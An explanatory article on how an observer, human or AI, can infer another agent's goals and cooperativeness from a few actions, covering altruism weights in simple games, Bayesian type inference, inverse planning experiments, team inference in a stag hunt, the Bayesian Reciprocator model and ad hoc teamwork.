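# Inferring other agents' goals and cooperativeness from few interactions

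## What it means to infer another agent's goals and cooperativeness

Inferring another agent's goals means working out from its behavior which outcomes it wants and how much it cares what happens to others. People do this all the time, using what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to explain and predict others' behavior by their beliefs, desires and intentions. Game theorists, roboticists and AI researchers study the same problem for machines, because software that deals with people or other software has to decide whom to rely on, often early.

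Suppose an AI system joins a project where five unfamiliar agents, some of which may be people and some programs, are already working. The system needs a partner for a job that will go well if both partners do their share and badly if only one does. So far it has watched each agent make two or three decisions. One agent shared data it could have kept, another kept data it could have shared, and the other three did little to show whether they would cooperate. The system must use this evidence to decide which agents to approach, which to avoid and which to watch for longer.

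*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) calls this the problem of understanding, and lists it with communication, commitment and institutions as one of the things cooperation depends on. An agent has to understand the consequences of actions and other agents' behaviour, preferences and beliefs, including their beliefs about its own beliefs. Ignorance of preferences alone can leave both agents worse off, even when their interests do not conflict. In one example, two researchers, Row and Column, each pick a problem to work on. Column strictly prefers problem C and would like company, while Row is happy with either problem as long as they work on it together. If Row does not know what Column prefers, Row may pick problem D, and both lose out.

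Dafoe and colleagues think it is generally implausible to learn another agent's strategy from behaviour alone, without inferring its preferences. Most games allow far too many strategies to search through, nobody can observe a strategy directly, and an agent may gain by misrepresenting its own. These difficulties are why researchers are interested in the causes of an agent's behaviour, such as what it knows, wants and believes.

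### The basic terms

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a program, or a robot. The observer is the agent forming beliefs about the others, and it may also take part in the interaction. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation, and it may involve chance. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for an agent, leaving aside how the agent feels about anyone else.

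In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game built from these parts, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) uses the payoffs below, with the agent's own payoff first in each cell.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
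| **Agent defects** | 0, −5 | −3, −3 |

Defecting earns the agent more whatever the other agent does. It gets 0 instead of −1 against a cooperator, and −3 instead of −5 against a defector. The other agent faces the same payoffs. If each considers only its own payoff, both defect and get −3, although each would have got −1 if both had cooperated.

In a repeated game, the same agents play the same game many times, and a policy can depend on everything that has happened so far. For example, tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's previous move. Grim, a harsher policy, cooperates until the other agent defects, then defects in every later round.

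### Four things that are easy to confuse

"Cooperative" can describe an agent's feelings, its conduct or the position it is in, so we need separate names for four things.

An agent wants certain outcomes for itself, and its payoffs record these. It also cares to some degree about the payoffs of others. A single number, the altruism level λ, can stand for that degree if the agent values an outcome at

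own payoff + λ × the other's payoff.

At λ = 1, the agent values the other's gain as much as its own. At λ = 0, it is indifferent to the other's gain, and at λ = −1, it would give up to one unit of its own to take one unit from the other. From here on, "cooperative" means that an agent's λ is clearly above zero, "neutral" that it is near zero, and "competitive" that it is clearly below zero. These labels don't describe how the agent behaves or whether the situation rewards cooperation.

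Agents with no concern for others cooperate whenever doing so serves their own interests. In the Stag Hunt, as Dafoe and colleagues set it out, two agents who hunt a stag together get 1 each, an agent who hunts the stag alone gets −1.2, and an agent who hunts hare gets 0 whatever the other does. An agent with λ = 0 will hunt the stag if it thinks the chance of being joined is above about 55%. Repetition can also lead a self-interested agent to cooperate. Over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against Grim, an agent that always defects gets 0 in the first round and −3 in each of the other nine, for a total of −27. If it cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last, its total is −9. A wholly self-interested agent that knows it faces Grim will therefore cooperate nine times in a row, and an observer who counts friendly acts will badly misjudge it.

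The opposite mistake is also possible. In a single prisoner's dilemma, an agent with λ = 0.5 values cooperating at −1.5 and defecting at −2.5 if the other agent cooperates. If the other defects, it values cooperating at −5 and defecting at −4.5. It therefore cooperates only if it thinks the other will cooperate with probability above one third. An altruistic agent will defect if it is confident that its partner will defect, so its single move reflects its expectations as much as its values.

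If games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the outcomes, there are 144 games with two players and two actions each. Dafoe and colleagues point out that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. In much of ordinary life, then, a self-interested agent would behave helpfully anyway.

### One choice among three

An observer can learn about λ best from choices in which the other party has no move to make. The agent's choice then doesn't depend on what it expects the other party to do, and the agent has no reason to bargain with or fear that party. Experimenters call such a task a dictator game. For example, an agent might have to choose one of three options.

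| Option | Payoff to the agent | Payoff to the other | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 + 5λ |
| B | 6 | 1 | 6 + λ |
| C | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The agent picks A if its λ is above 0.25, because 5 + 5λ is then greater than 6 + λ. It picks B if λ is between −1 and 0.25. If λ is below −1, it picks C, because 6 + λ is then less than 5. Choosing C over B means giving up one unit of its own to deprive the other of one.

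Real agents make mistakes or act for reasons the table leaves out, so an observer cannot be certain of an agent's goals or cooperativeness from one choice and has to use probabilities. The observer starts with a list of types. Each type is a hypothesis about what kind of agent the other is, and it specifies how such an agent would act. The prior is the probability the observer gives each type before seeing anything. The likelihood is the probability that an agent of that type would have acted as this one did. The posterior is the probability of the type given the action. To compute it with Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies each type's prior by its likelihood, then divides by the sum of these products over all types so that the posteriors add up to one.

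Suppose an agent is equally likely to be cooperative, neutral or competitive. Cooperative agents favour option A, neutral agents B and competitive agents C. An agent picks its type's favourite with probability 0.8 and each of the other two options with probability 0.1. After the agent picks A once, the probabilities that it is cooperative, neutral or competitive are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.1 to 0.1. Each further choice multiplies each type's term in the ratio by the probability that an agent of that type would make that choice.

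| Choices seen | Cooperative | Neutral | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| A, A | 97% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| A, B | 47% | 47% | 6% |

The last row needs a fourth verdict, "unknown", which an observer should return when no class is probable enough to act on. The probability required depends on the stakes. If a good partner would bring a gain G and a bad one a loss L, working together is worthwhile when the probability of a good partner exceeds L / (G + L). If the loss is three times the gain, the threshold is 75% and one A is enough. If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 90% and the observer needs a second A. The sequence A, B is not enough in either case.

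The prior matters a good deal with so few observations. If only one stranger in ten is cooperative and the rest split evenly between the other two classes, the first A raises the probability that a stranger is cooperative to 47%, the second raises it to 88%, and it takes a third to reach 98%.

The result also depends on the likelihoods, which are simply assumed in this example. A common way to derive them is the softmax rule, under which the probability of an option grows exponentially with its value to the agent, so mistakes that lose more value are rarer. Suppose λ is 1 for the cooperative type, 0 for the neutral and −1.5 for the competitive, with a moderate amount of noise (a softmax "temperature" of 1). After one A, the probability of the cooperative type is 82%, much as before, but nearly all the remaining probability is now on the neutral type, which loses only one unit by picking A.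 A followed by B, which previously produced a tie, now gives 73% neutral and 27% cooperative.

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, studied how people make this kind of inference. In one experiment, 83 participants watched four programmed agents choose between two splits of points and predicted their next choices. The agents were utilitarian, selfish, competitive and masochistic, with respective weights of (1, 1), (1, 0), (1, −1) and (−1, 0) on their own and the other's payoff. Many choices did little to distinguish the agents. For example, the utilitarian, selfish and competitive agents all took an option that gave them 4 more points and the other 2 more. Of those three, only the utilitarian would give up 2 points so that the other gained 4.

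Their results also raise a doubt about sorting agents into classes at all. A model in which the observer holds graded beliefs over the two weights matched participants' predictions far better than any model with a handful of discrete types. It scored 5,811 on a measure of error where lower is better, while the best of more than 15,000 discrete models scored roughly 8,500. This is evidence about how people picture others, not about how an observer should. A discrete model that started with the true mix of the four agents, for instance, scored 17,381, worse than random guessing at 13,272, because the participants did not reason as if they knew that mix. An observer can still combine the two approaches by keeping a graded posterior over λ and adding up the probability in each range when it needs to classify an agent.

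The grading matters because the three-option menu is coarse. Stanley and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 73 students made choices that affected one another. Most people put a reliably positive weight on a stranger's payoff but weighted their own about nine times as much. This suggests a λ near 0.11, though only roughly, because the full model also has terms for inequality. Someone with that λ picks B, so the observer classifies a mildly kind person as neutral. A mildly spiteful agent with λ = −0.5 also picks B. Raising the agent's own payoff in option C from 5 to 5.9 would expose the spiteful agent, because it would then lose almost nothing by choosing C, and the border between B and C would move from λ = −1 to λ = −0.1.

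This arithmetic assumes that the observer knows what each option is worth to the agent. Suppose the agent enjoys the task that comes with A and privately values A at 7 instead of 5. It will then choose A at any λ above −0.25, so even a neutral agent will pick A every time, and the observer will grow steadily more confident that it is generous. Each choice depends on both what the agent wants for itself and how much it cares about others, and in some settings λ provably cannot be recovered even from unlimited data.

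### Agents that answer in kind

A reciprocator cooperates only with those it believes to be cooperating. Many people behave like this, and so does tit-for-tat, if we treat its copying as a crude belief about the partner. Such an agent fits none of the three fixed classes because its λ, the weight it puts on the other agent's payoff, rises and falls with how cooperative it believes that agent to be. The Bayesian Reciprocator model formalizes this idea.

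The observer from the example cannot identify a reciprocator, because that type is not on its list. Suppose the reciprocator picks A three times with a partner it trusts, then B three times with one it distrusts. After pooling the six choices, the observer gives the cooperative and neutral types almost exactly 50% each. Six more choices of the same kind would only rule out "competitive" more firmly, so the observer stays at "unknown" however long it watches. If it had seen only the choices made with the trusted partner, it would have been more than 99% sure that the agent was cooperative, and it would have been wrong about what the agent would do next if that partner ever let it down.

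Sometimes an observer cannot tell two types of agent apart because it always cooperates. Albrecht and colleagues work through ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against an agent that is either Grim or "Coop", which cooperates unconditionally. As long as the observer cooperates, the two act identically, so its beliefs about which one it faces do not change. A single defection would distinguish them at once but could lower the observer's score. If it kept defecting, it would finish on 0 against Coop and −27 against Grim, compared with −10 for cooperating throughout.

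The remedy is to use types richer than values of λ. If each type is a complete policy, which maps the whole history of play to probabilities over actions, the set of types can include Grim, tit-for-tat and other reciprocators. But the observer then has to distinguish among many more hypotheses with only a handful of observations.

### Families of method

Albrecht and Stone (2018), in their survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model of another agent as a function that takes in some part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about that agent, such as its next action, goal or class. They sort the methods for building such models into seven families.

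| Family | What the observer does | Main strength | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy reconstruction | Fits a model of the agent's action probabilities to its past actions | Can learn a wide range of behaviour | May need many observations |
| Type-based reasoning | Weighs a list of known types by how well each predicted the actions | Fast if the true type, or a similar one, is listed | Wrong predictions if it is not, and the beliefs do not reveal the error |
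| Classification | Assigns a label, such as "aggressive", with a trained classifier | Can predict many kinds of property | Needs much data beforehand; hard to update during play |
| Plan recognition | Finds goals and plans that would explain the actions | Helps with long-range planning | Plan libraries are laborious to write and may be incomplete |
| Recursive reasoning | Simulates the other's reasoning about the observer | Covers beliefs about beliefs | Expensive to compute; assumes a rational agent |
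| Graphical models | Draws the agent's decision process as a network of causes and preferences | Detailed picture of beliefs and preferences | Scales poorly to long sequences of decisions |
| Group modelling | Predicts a team's joint actions or goals | Captures coordination between agents | Very complex, because the members depend on one another |

With few interactions, the trade-off that matters most is between policy reconstruction and type-based reasoning. Fictitious play, the oldest form of policy reconstruction, just counts how often the agent has taken each action, and after three observations those counts are nearly worthless. An observer with a good list of types may need only those three observations, because it starts with knowledge of how the agent might behave. The reciprocator example shows what happens when that knowledge is wrong.

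These families of methods also rest on assumptions that may not hold for an unfamiliar agent. Albrecht and Stone note that early methods assumed that the other agent's behaviour was fixed, which rules out an agent that is itself learning. Many methods assume that agents choose independently, and so treat a coordinated team as unrelated individuals. The vast majority of plan-recognition methods assume that the agent does not know it is being watched, which is doubtful when agents can gain from looking cooperative.

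This work has led to four views of how an observer can manage with only a few interactions. The first is inverse planning, in which the observer assumes the other agent chose rationally and infers which goals would make its actions sensible. The second is to match the agent to types the observer already knows, which is common in research on ad hoc teamwork, where agents must work with teammates they have never met or trained with. The third, a newer proposal, leaves the list of hypotheses open. A language model generates descriptions of what the agent might want, and the observer tests each one against what the agent does next. The fourth is that the observer doesn't need to infer the agent's goals if it can choose actions that turn out acceptably whatever those goals are.

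## The view that goals can be read backwards from rational choices

Inverse planning rests on the strong assumption that agents tend to choose efficient means to their ends. If they do, an observer can learn a lot from one action, because it would have been a poor choice under most of the goals the agent might have had. Computational cognitive scientists, including Chris Baker, Joshua Tenenbaum, Tomer Ullman and Max Kleiman-Weiner, developed this view to explain how people infer so much from so little behaviour.

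Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) begin *Action understanding as inverse planning* with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, finished an errand such as posting a letter, or just be erratic. They compare the observer's problem to vision, which reverses computer graphics by inferring a scene from an image, even though many scenes could produce the same image. Many goals could likewise produce the same walk, so observers can choose among them only if they already know a good deal about what agents want and how they plan.

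### From goals to actions and back

The observer first works forwards. For each goal the agent might have, it asks what a sensible agent with that goal would do. This takes a model of the situation that covers the available actions, their effects and their costs. From the model the observer computes a value Q for each action, which is the total payoff the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plans well afterwards. The probability of the action is then

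P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × Q(action, goal)),

where ∝ means that the observer rescales the results so that they add up to one over all the available actions. This is the softmax rule from the three-option example, and β is one divided by the temperature.

The observer then works backwards with Bayes' rule, with goals in place of types:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(first action | goal) × P(second action | goal) × …

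β measures how reliably the agent picks its best action. At β = 0, the agent is equally likely to take any action whatever its goal, so its behaviour carries no information about that goal. In the limit of infinite β, the agent never makes a mistake, so a single action that is not the best one for a goal rules that goal out.

Suppose an agent has to get past a wall with a gap in it. Walking around the wall instead of through the gap adds two steps on the way to B but saves one on the way to A. An observer who at first thinks the agent is equally likely to want A or B then sees it walk around.

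| β | Chance of walking round if it wants A | Chance of walking round if it wants B | Posterior for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 27% | 70% |
| 1 | 73% | 12% | 86% |
| 2 | 88% | 2% | 98% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.005% | over 99.9% |

An observer that assumes a high β is almost certain of the goal after one decision, but it also makes the largest error if that β is wrong. If the agent wanted B and didn't notice the gap, the observer with β = 5 is almost certain of the wrong goal, while the one with β = 1 still gives the right goal a probability of 14%. Baker and colleagues describe the same trade-off for whole paths. A high β fits the shortest path very well and a wandering path very badly, while a low β fits most paths moderately well and none closely.

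Their first experiment used walls like this one. Sixteen participants watched "aliens" cross a grid towards one of three marked goals in 99 animated clips, and rated how likely each goal was when the clip paused partway. When the wall was solid, the best routes to A and B were nearly the same until the agent had passed the wall, and participants gave the two goals similar ratings up to that point. After one more step, their ratings clearly favoured one goal. When the wall had a gap and the agent walked round the wall anyway, participants rated B as less likely much earlier, because an agent heading for B would have gone through the gap. An observer who records only what agents do, and not what else they could have done, will miss this kind of evidence.

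In some clips the agent walked round the wall and then turned towards B. A model in which the agent has one fixed goal can explain this only as noise. Baker and colleagues compared it with a model in which the goal can change after any step, a model in which the agent may have a subgoal on the way, and a simple rule that the agent wants whatever it last moved towards. The changing-goal model predicted participants' ratings best, and Baker and colleagues illustrate its fit with β = 2 and a 25% chance of a change at each step. Allowing for change makes it harder to infer a goal from few observations, because the more readily goals can change, the less an observer can learn about the present goal from an old action. The observer's confidence therefore grows more slowly than the multiplication above suggests.

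These models also assumed that the agent could see the whole maze. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses the same exponential rule without that assumption. Each action depends on the cost of the best plan from the state the agent believes it is in, and the observer infers the agent's goal and beliefs together. An agent that walks round the wall might want A, or might want B and not know about the gap. Considering both possibilities protects the observer from the overconfidence in the last row of the table, but the observer now has to distinguish among more hypotheses using a single action.

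### Goals about other agents' goals

The aliens wanted to reach places, but to judge cooperativeness, an observer needs to recognise goals that concern other agents. No particular movement identifies these goals. An agent can help another by pushing it forward, moving an obstacle or stepping out of its way, but the same movements could hinder it in a different maze.

Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, therefore defined helping and hindering by how one agent's payoff depends on another's. A social agent in their model values an outcome at

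ρ × the other agent's expected payoff − the cost of its own action.

A helper has a positive ρ and a hinderer a negative one, and the size of ρ measures how much the agent cares about the other relative to its own effort. The parameter plays much the same role as the altruism level λ. To compute the expected payoff, the social agent needs a model of what the other wants and how it will plan. The observer has to infer both agents' goals at once, because moving a boulder only counts as help if the other agent wanted to get past it. Ullman and colleagues modeled only this first level of nesting, so their social agent reasons about the other's plans but not about what the other thinks of the social agent's reasoning.

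In the experiment, 20 adults watched a Small agent and a Large agent in a maze that contained a flower and a tree. Small wanted either the flower or the tree. Large, who could push Small and a boulder, wanted one of the objects or wanted to help or hinder Small. Each of the 24 scenarios stopped at four points, so each participant judged 96 clips. Ullman and colleagues set β to 2 and compared inverse planning with a rival model that used ten visual cues, such as the distance from Large to Small and how that distance had just changed. They fitted the cue weights to the participants' average judgments, which gave the rival model a considerable advantage.

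| Correlation with participants' judgments | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Large wants the flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Large wants the tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Large is helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Large is hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| All goals, after the full video | 0.97 | 0.77 |

Visual cues were slightly better for working out which object Large wanted, but often couldn't distinguish helping from hindering. In one scenario, Large took a single step off a goal object and blocked Small's path. For both participants and the inverse planning model, this was strong evidence of hindering, but the cue model's output was still ambiguous eight frames later. The cue model also transferred badly. After training on scenarios without a movable boulder, its judgments had a correlation of only 0.42 with people's on scenarios with one.

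Inverse planning can miss help that people recognize, because it expects helpers to act efficiently. In one clip, Small is about to reach the flower when Large pushes it one step closer and goes off to the tree. People saw this as help. The model did not, because Small would have reached the flower anyway and Large could have saved itself the effort. Ullman and colleagues also note that people often help with a task that is very unlikely to succeed, whereas an agent following their formula would not.

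Agents can also show concern for others in choices that are mainly about themselves. Davis, Carlson and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying social partners through indirect prosociality*, studied people choosing first from a shared supply of snacks, with the next person getting whatever was left. The value of a choice is a weighted sum of the chooser's own reward and the reward the chooser expects the next person to get. Suppose the chooser values a cupcake at 3 and a donut at 2, but takes the donut. If the chooser knows that the next person values the cupcake at 4 and the donut at 1, the chooser gives up one unit of reward so that the next person gains three, which makes sense for anyone who weights the other's reward at more than a third of their own. If the chooser knows nothing about the next person's tastes, the next person's expected reward is the same either way, so taking the donut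 looks like a mistake.

Participants judged choosers in roughly this way, and simpler models that left out what the chooser knew could not explain their judgments. When Davis and colleagues told participants how much the chooser cared about the other person, participants instead used the choice to infer what the chooser knew about that person's tastes.

### Who is on whose side

With more than two agents, the observer also has to work out who is cooperating with whom, because an agent may cooperate with one neighbour to compete against another. The five agents on the project described earlier could be divided into teams in 52 ways, including those in which some or all work alone.

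Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Minds*, built hypotheses about teams from three operations. Joint planning treats a team as one agent that controls all its members and maximises the sum of their payoffs, then gives each member its part of the plan. Best response finds the plan that maximises a single agent's payoff when the others' policies are fixed. Replacement removes some agents from the game and makes their policies part of the environment, which leaves a smaller game for the rest.

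An observer can combine these operations to describe many kinds of alliance. For example, to model the hypothesis that agent A is playing for itself against a team of B and C, the observer first gives A a crude policy, such as moving at random, and treats it as part of the environment. It then plans jointly for B and C in the game that remains. Finally, it treats their policies as part of the environment and finds A's best response. The exponential rule turns the values of A's actions into probabilities that predict how A would act if the hypothesis were true. The observer can nest such hypotheses without end, so it has to cap the depth or give deeper ones a lower prior.

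Shum and colleagues used a stag hunt on a grid, with three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hare was worth 1 point to the hunter who caught it. A stag was worth 20 points to share, but the stags ran away, and at least two hunters had to step onto a stag's square at the same moment to catch it. The researchers showed 37 people nine scenes, each lasting three moves, and asked them after each move which hunters were cooperating. A hunter who walks past a hare towards a stag is probably counting on someone else, and a single move often showed who. In one scene, hunter A seemed to be following hunter B to a stag, then turned back for a hare, which reversed both the participants' judgments and the model's inferences.

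The model's beliefs correlated at 0.90 with people's ratings when it averaged over all its hypotheses, weighted by posterior probability. Using only the most likely hypothesis lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.86, but raised the typical error from 0.18 to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. An observer with little evidence does better to keep the whole posterior than to act as if its best guess were true.

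In a second experiment, participants predicted each hunter's next move. The model's predictions correlated with theirs at 0.74, compared with 0.38 for a model in which every agent responds to slightly less sophisticated versions of the others. This alternative includes strategic reasoning but cannot represent joint goals, so its weaker correlation suggests that people rely on the idea of a team to make sense of what they see.

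The model drew stronger conclusions than people did, and it started with an even prior, whereas people may expect cooperation from the outset. The computation the method needs also grows quickly with the number of agents, and Shum and colleagues say that it does not easily capture dislike or punishment. Its hypotheses therefore do not naturally include an agent with a clearly negative λ.

All of these experiments measured agreement with human observers, who may be wrong about a real agent. They support inverse planning as an account of how people infer others' goals, but they don't show whether an AI system would benefit from acting on such inferences.

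### The Bayesian Reciprocator

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, put this to the test with an agent that both infers and acts. The Bayesian Reciprocator values an outcome at

its own payoff + the sum, over all the others, of (each one's payoff × its belief that this agent has the same utility function).

The Reciprocator cares about another agent to the extent that it believes the other shares its utility function, the rule by which an agent values outcomes. The weight it gives the other's payoff, λ, is the probability it assigns to the other being a Reciprocator. At λ = 1 it values the other's payoff as much as its own, and at λ = 0 it ignores that payoff.

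Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues mainly study the Reciprocator alongside two other types, a Selfish player with λ = 0 and an Altruistic player with λ = 1 towards everyone. The Reciprocator initially gives a stranger a 50% chance of being its own type and splits the rest evenly between the other two. After each action, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. The likelihood is a simpler version of the exponential rule, in which each type takes its most valued action except for a small probability of slipping and doing something else. The probability of a slip doesn't depend on how much value the agent loses by it.

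#### One gift or refusal

In the Give-Keep game, a donor either gives up 1 so that another player receives 3, or keeps it. A Selfish donor keeps, since giving is worth −1 to it. An Altruistic donor gives, since giving is worth −1 + 3 = 2 to it. Giving is worth −1 + 3b to a Reciprocator, where b is the probability it assigns to the receiver also being a Reciprocator, so it gives whenever b is above one third. The prior is 50%, so Reciprocators start by giving.

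Suppose two players, Alice and Bob, take turns as donor, and Bob is a Reciprocator. The table shows what Bob believes about Alice after her first decision, assuming a 2.5% chance of a slip. In the last two rows, Bob went first and kept.

| Bob's earlier move | Alice's move | Reciprocator | Selfish | Altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gives | 66% | 1% | 33% |
| None | Keeps | 5% | 93% | 2% |
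| Kept | Keeps | 66% | 33% | 1% |
| Kept | Gives | 5% | 2% | 93% |

If Alice moves first and keeps, Bob is 93% sure that she is Selfish, and he keeps too. If she keeps after Bob has already kept, he gives her a 66% chance of being a Reciprocator, because a Reciprocator who had seen him keep would have concluded that he was probably Selfish and kept for that reason.

To tell these two refusals apart, Bob has to model what Alice believes about him. Suppose he is a Reciprocator who meant to give on his first turn and slipped. If he forgets that Alice saw this, he will interpret her refusal as in the second row, decide that she is Selfish and keep again. That will make her more confident that he is Selfish, and they will go on refusing each other until another slip breaks the pattern. If he takes her view into account, he still sees a 66% chance that she is a Reciprocator, so he gives on his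 next turn. The probability Alice assigns to Bob being a Reciprocator had dropped to 5% after his slip, and his gift raises it to exactly 50%, which is enough for her to give as well.

The bottom row shows a drawback of the rule. An Alice who gives after Bob has kept is almost certainly Altruistic, so Bob's belief that she is a Reciprocator falls to 5% and he gives her nothing. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the Reciprocator a "parochial cooperator" because it values only those it recognises as its own type. It accepts gifts from an unconditional helper without returning them.

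#### Beliefs about beliefs

Modelling another agent's beliefs can easily lead to an infinite regress. Bob needs to know what Alice believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on. Modellers commonly stop after a fixed number of levels, but Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues object that the resulting beliefs are unstable and that the number of models grows exponentially with the number of players.

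Their own solution is to keep track of what each group of players has observed together. Bob assumes that Alice's beliefs are those of an imaginary outsider who starts from the shared prior and has seen exactly what both of them have seen. Alice assumes the same about Bob. Since their shared observations are the same for both, a single set of beliefs is enough, and neither has to imagine further levels of beliefs about each other's beliefs. The calculation above worked this way. Bob could tell how Alice would react to his slip because both had seen it.

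The number of sets of beliefs each player must store depends on who sees what. If every player sees everything, one shared set covers the whole population. If all interactions are private, the number grows in proportion to the number of players. It can be much larger when different groups see different events, because a player may then need a set for every possible group of observers, or as many as 1,024 sets with ten players.

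#### Games that never repeat

In ordinary life, the same two people rarely face exactly the same choice twice. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore built a Game Generator, which produces a new decision for every interaction. It draws the options at random, and each one lets the donor give up some amount, possibly zero, so that another player gains a larger amount. The donor can always do nothing. No option has a label such as "cooperate", so players have to judge what an action means from its payoffs, and a rule such as tit-for-tat has no labeled move to copy.

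The evolutionary test simulated a population of ten players, with a 2.5% rate of action errors, to find which type would be most common in the long run. Players were more likely to copy the types of those who earned more, and occasionally a player switched type at random.

When pairs of players met only once or twice, Selfish players did best. From about three rounds per pair, the Reciprocator became the most common type. With nine rounds, it stayed ahead of the Selfish player as long as the error rate was below 30%. Reciprocators need longer games when the error rate is higher, because each action is then weaker evidence of a player's type. Where Reciprocators were common, the whole population earned more.

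In further simulations, each pair met at most once but others could watch. Selfish players did best when others rarely saw what happened, and Reciprocators took over as more interactions became public. Cooperation could survive with more than 20% of actions going wrong, provided enough of them were public. Errors in observation were much more damaging. Even with every interaction public, Selfish players won once players misperceived 7.5% of what they saw.

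This difference follows from how the Reciprocator handles beliefs about other agents' beliefs. When Alice slips, everyone sees the same slip, so their beliefs still match. But if Bob misperceives something, he and Alice have different evidence, and each assumes the other saw the same thing. If Alice then refuses someone for a good reason that Bob missed, he will mistake her refusal for selfishness.

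A Reciprocator could often recognise a Selfish partner after a few interactions, but needed longer to tell an Altruistic partner from another Reciprocator, because the two can behave alike. In the Give-Keep game, for example, both types give as long as the players trust each other. Each gift therefore leaves the odds between the two types at the two to one set by the prior, and Bob's belief that Alice is a Reciprocator can never rise above two thirds, however many gifts he sees.

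A choice that requires a larger sacrifice can separate the types. Suppose that after two gifts each way, Alice can give up 3 so that Bob gains 4. An Altruist would do it because the total gain is positive (−3 + 4 = 1). A Reciprocator would need to be more than 75% sure of Bob and is only 67% sure, so she would refuse. Her refusal would raise Bob's belief that she is a Reciprocator to almost 99%. Bob can also learn about Alice by watching her deal with others. In public games, Reciprocators identified Altruists faster because they could see Altruists giving to players already known to be Selfish.

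#### Motives and habits

An observer could instead learn how an agent usually responds, without asking why. Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games*, studied a player that does this in two versions of the prisoner's dilemma, one with larger rewards than the other. For each version, the player estimates the probability that its opponent will cooperate after a cooperation and after a defection. It then bases its own play on the most likely values of these four probabilities.

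This player did reasonably well against many fixed strategies, but what it learns would be of little use in the Game Generator, where no game repeats. Patra and colleagues also point out that when two such players meet, their beliefs can't converge, because neither has a fixed strategy for the other to discover. Two Bayesian Reciprocators also change their behaviour as they learn, but their utility functions stay the same, so each has something stable to infer about the other. This is a good reason to infer motives when interactions are few and varied, provided that the observer's hypotheses about motives are roughly right.

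### What the observer must already know

The Reciprocator learns quickly partly because its prior includes every type in the simulated population. In the main simulations, that prior covers only three types and assigns half its probability to the Reciprocator's own type. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues found that their results held when they varied this probability, but that doesn't show how well the Reciprocator would learn if its prior left out another agent's true type.

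The list also has no competitive type, and the Game Generator gives agents no way to harm each other. In Give-Keep, an agent with λ = −1 would keep, just as a Selfish one would, so Bob would treat the two alike. This mistake does him no harm because he only has to decide whether to give. An AI system choosing a partner who could later sabotage its work would need to tell the two types apart.

Qi and Vul (2020), in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, used a wider range of hypotheses. Their observer started with a uniform prior on λ from −2 to 2 and updated it by the exponential rule as the payoffs changed from round to round. After 100 rounds of varied games, it had a good estimate of λ for agents that acted as its model assumed. In prisoner's dilemmas, it couldn't tell how spiteful an agent was, because any agent with a negative λ always defected.

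However, a fine grid did not help with kinds of agents that the model left out. Qi and Vul's observer assumed that the other player was not modelling anyone. In prisoner's dilemmas, it inferred that a tit-for-tat agent was selfish and that a mind-reading agent whose true λ was 1 was only somewhat nice. These estimates still described how the agents tended to behave in those games, but they were wrong about why, so they could mislead the observer once the games changed.

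Inverse planning also relies on the observer knowing the payoffs. In the three-option example, a private taste made a neutral agent look generous, and a hidden cost can make a generous agent look selfish. Suppose Bob thinks that giving costs Alice 1, but she is short of funds and it really costs her 4. Even an Altruist would now keep, since −4 + 3 is negative, and so would a Reciprocator. Her refusal is therefore no evidence about her type, yet Bob concludes with 93% confidence that she is Selfish. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recognise that real agents have private tastes, and intend the Reciprocator to compare only the part of a utility function that concerns other people's welfare. But their simulations leave out private tastes, so they don't show how an observer who sees only behaviour could separate that part from the rest.

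Even a small error about payoffs can change the result. In their first model of the snack experiments, Davis and colleagues assumed that a second cupcake was worth as much as the first. Under that assumption, when the chooser knew nothing about the next person's tastes, leaving two cupcakes was as considerate as leaving one cupcake and one donut, although people see the mixed pair as more thoughtful. The model produced different results for the two choices only after the researchers added diminishing returns.

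Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that future agents could learn their priors from many partners and discover new types as they go. For now, the researcher supplies both the types and the payoffs, and a few actions are enough only because the observer has this information in advance.

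## The view that an agent should match others to types it has met

Researchers in ad hoc teamwork, including Peter Stone, Samuel Barrett and Stefano Albrecht, think an agent can often manage with less knowledge than inverse planning requires, because it can find a good response to new teammates without knowing why they act as they do. On this view, the agent should keep a library of behaviours, work out which one fits the new teammate's actions, and respond in the way that works best with that behaviour. Albrecht and Stone note that if an agent can predict a teammate's class of behaviour, it can use a strategy it computed in advance for that class.

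A library can also record habits, which inverse planning tends to treat as mistakes. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes a person who leaves home for either a grocery store to the northeast or a workplace to the southeast. Two routes to the store take equally long, but the person prefers the one that starts north, through a park. One day the person sets off east. An observer that assumes only that the person walks efficiently considers both destinations equally likely, while one that has watched earlier walks infers that the person is going to work.

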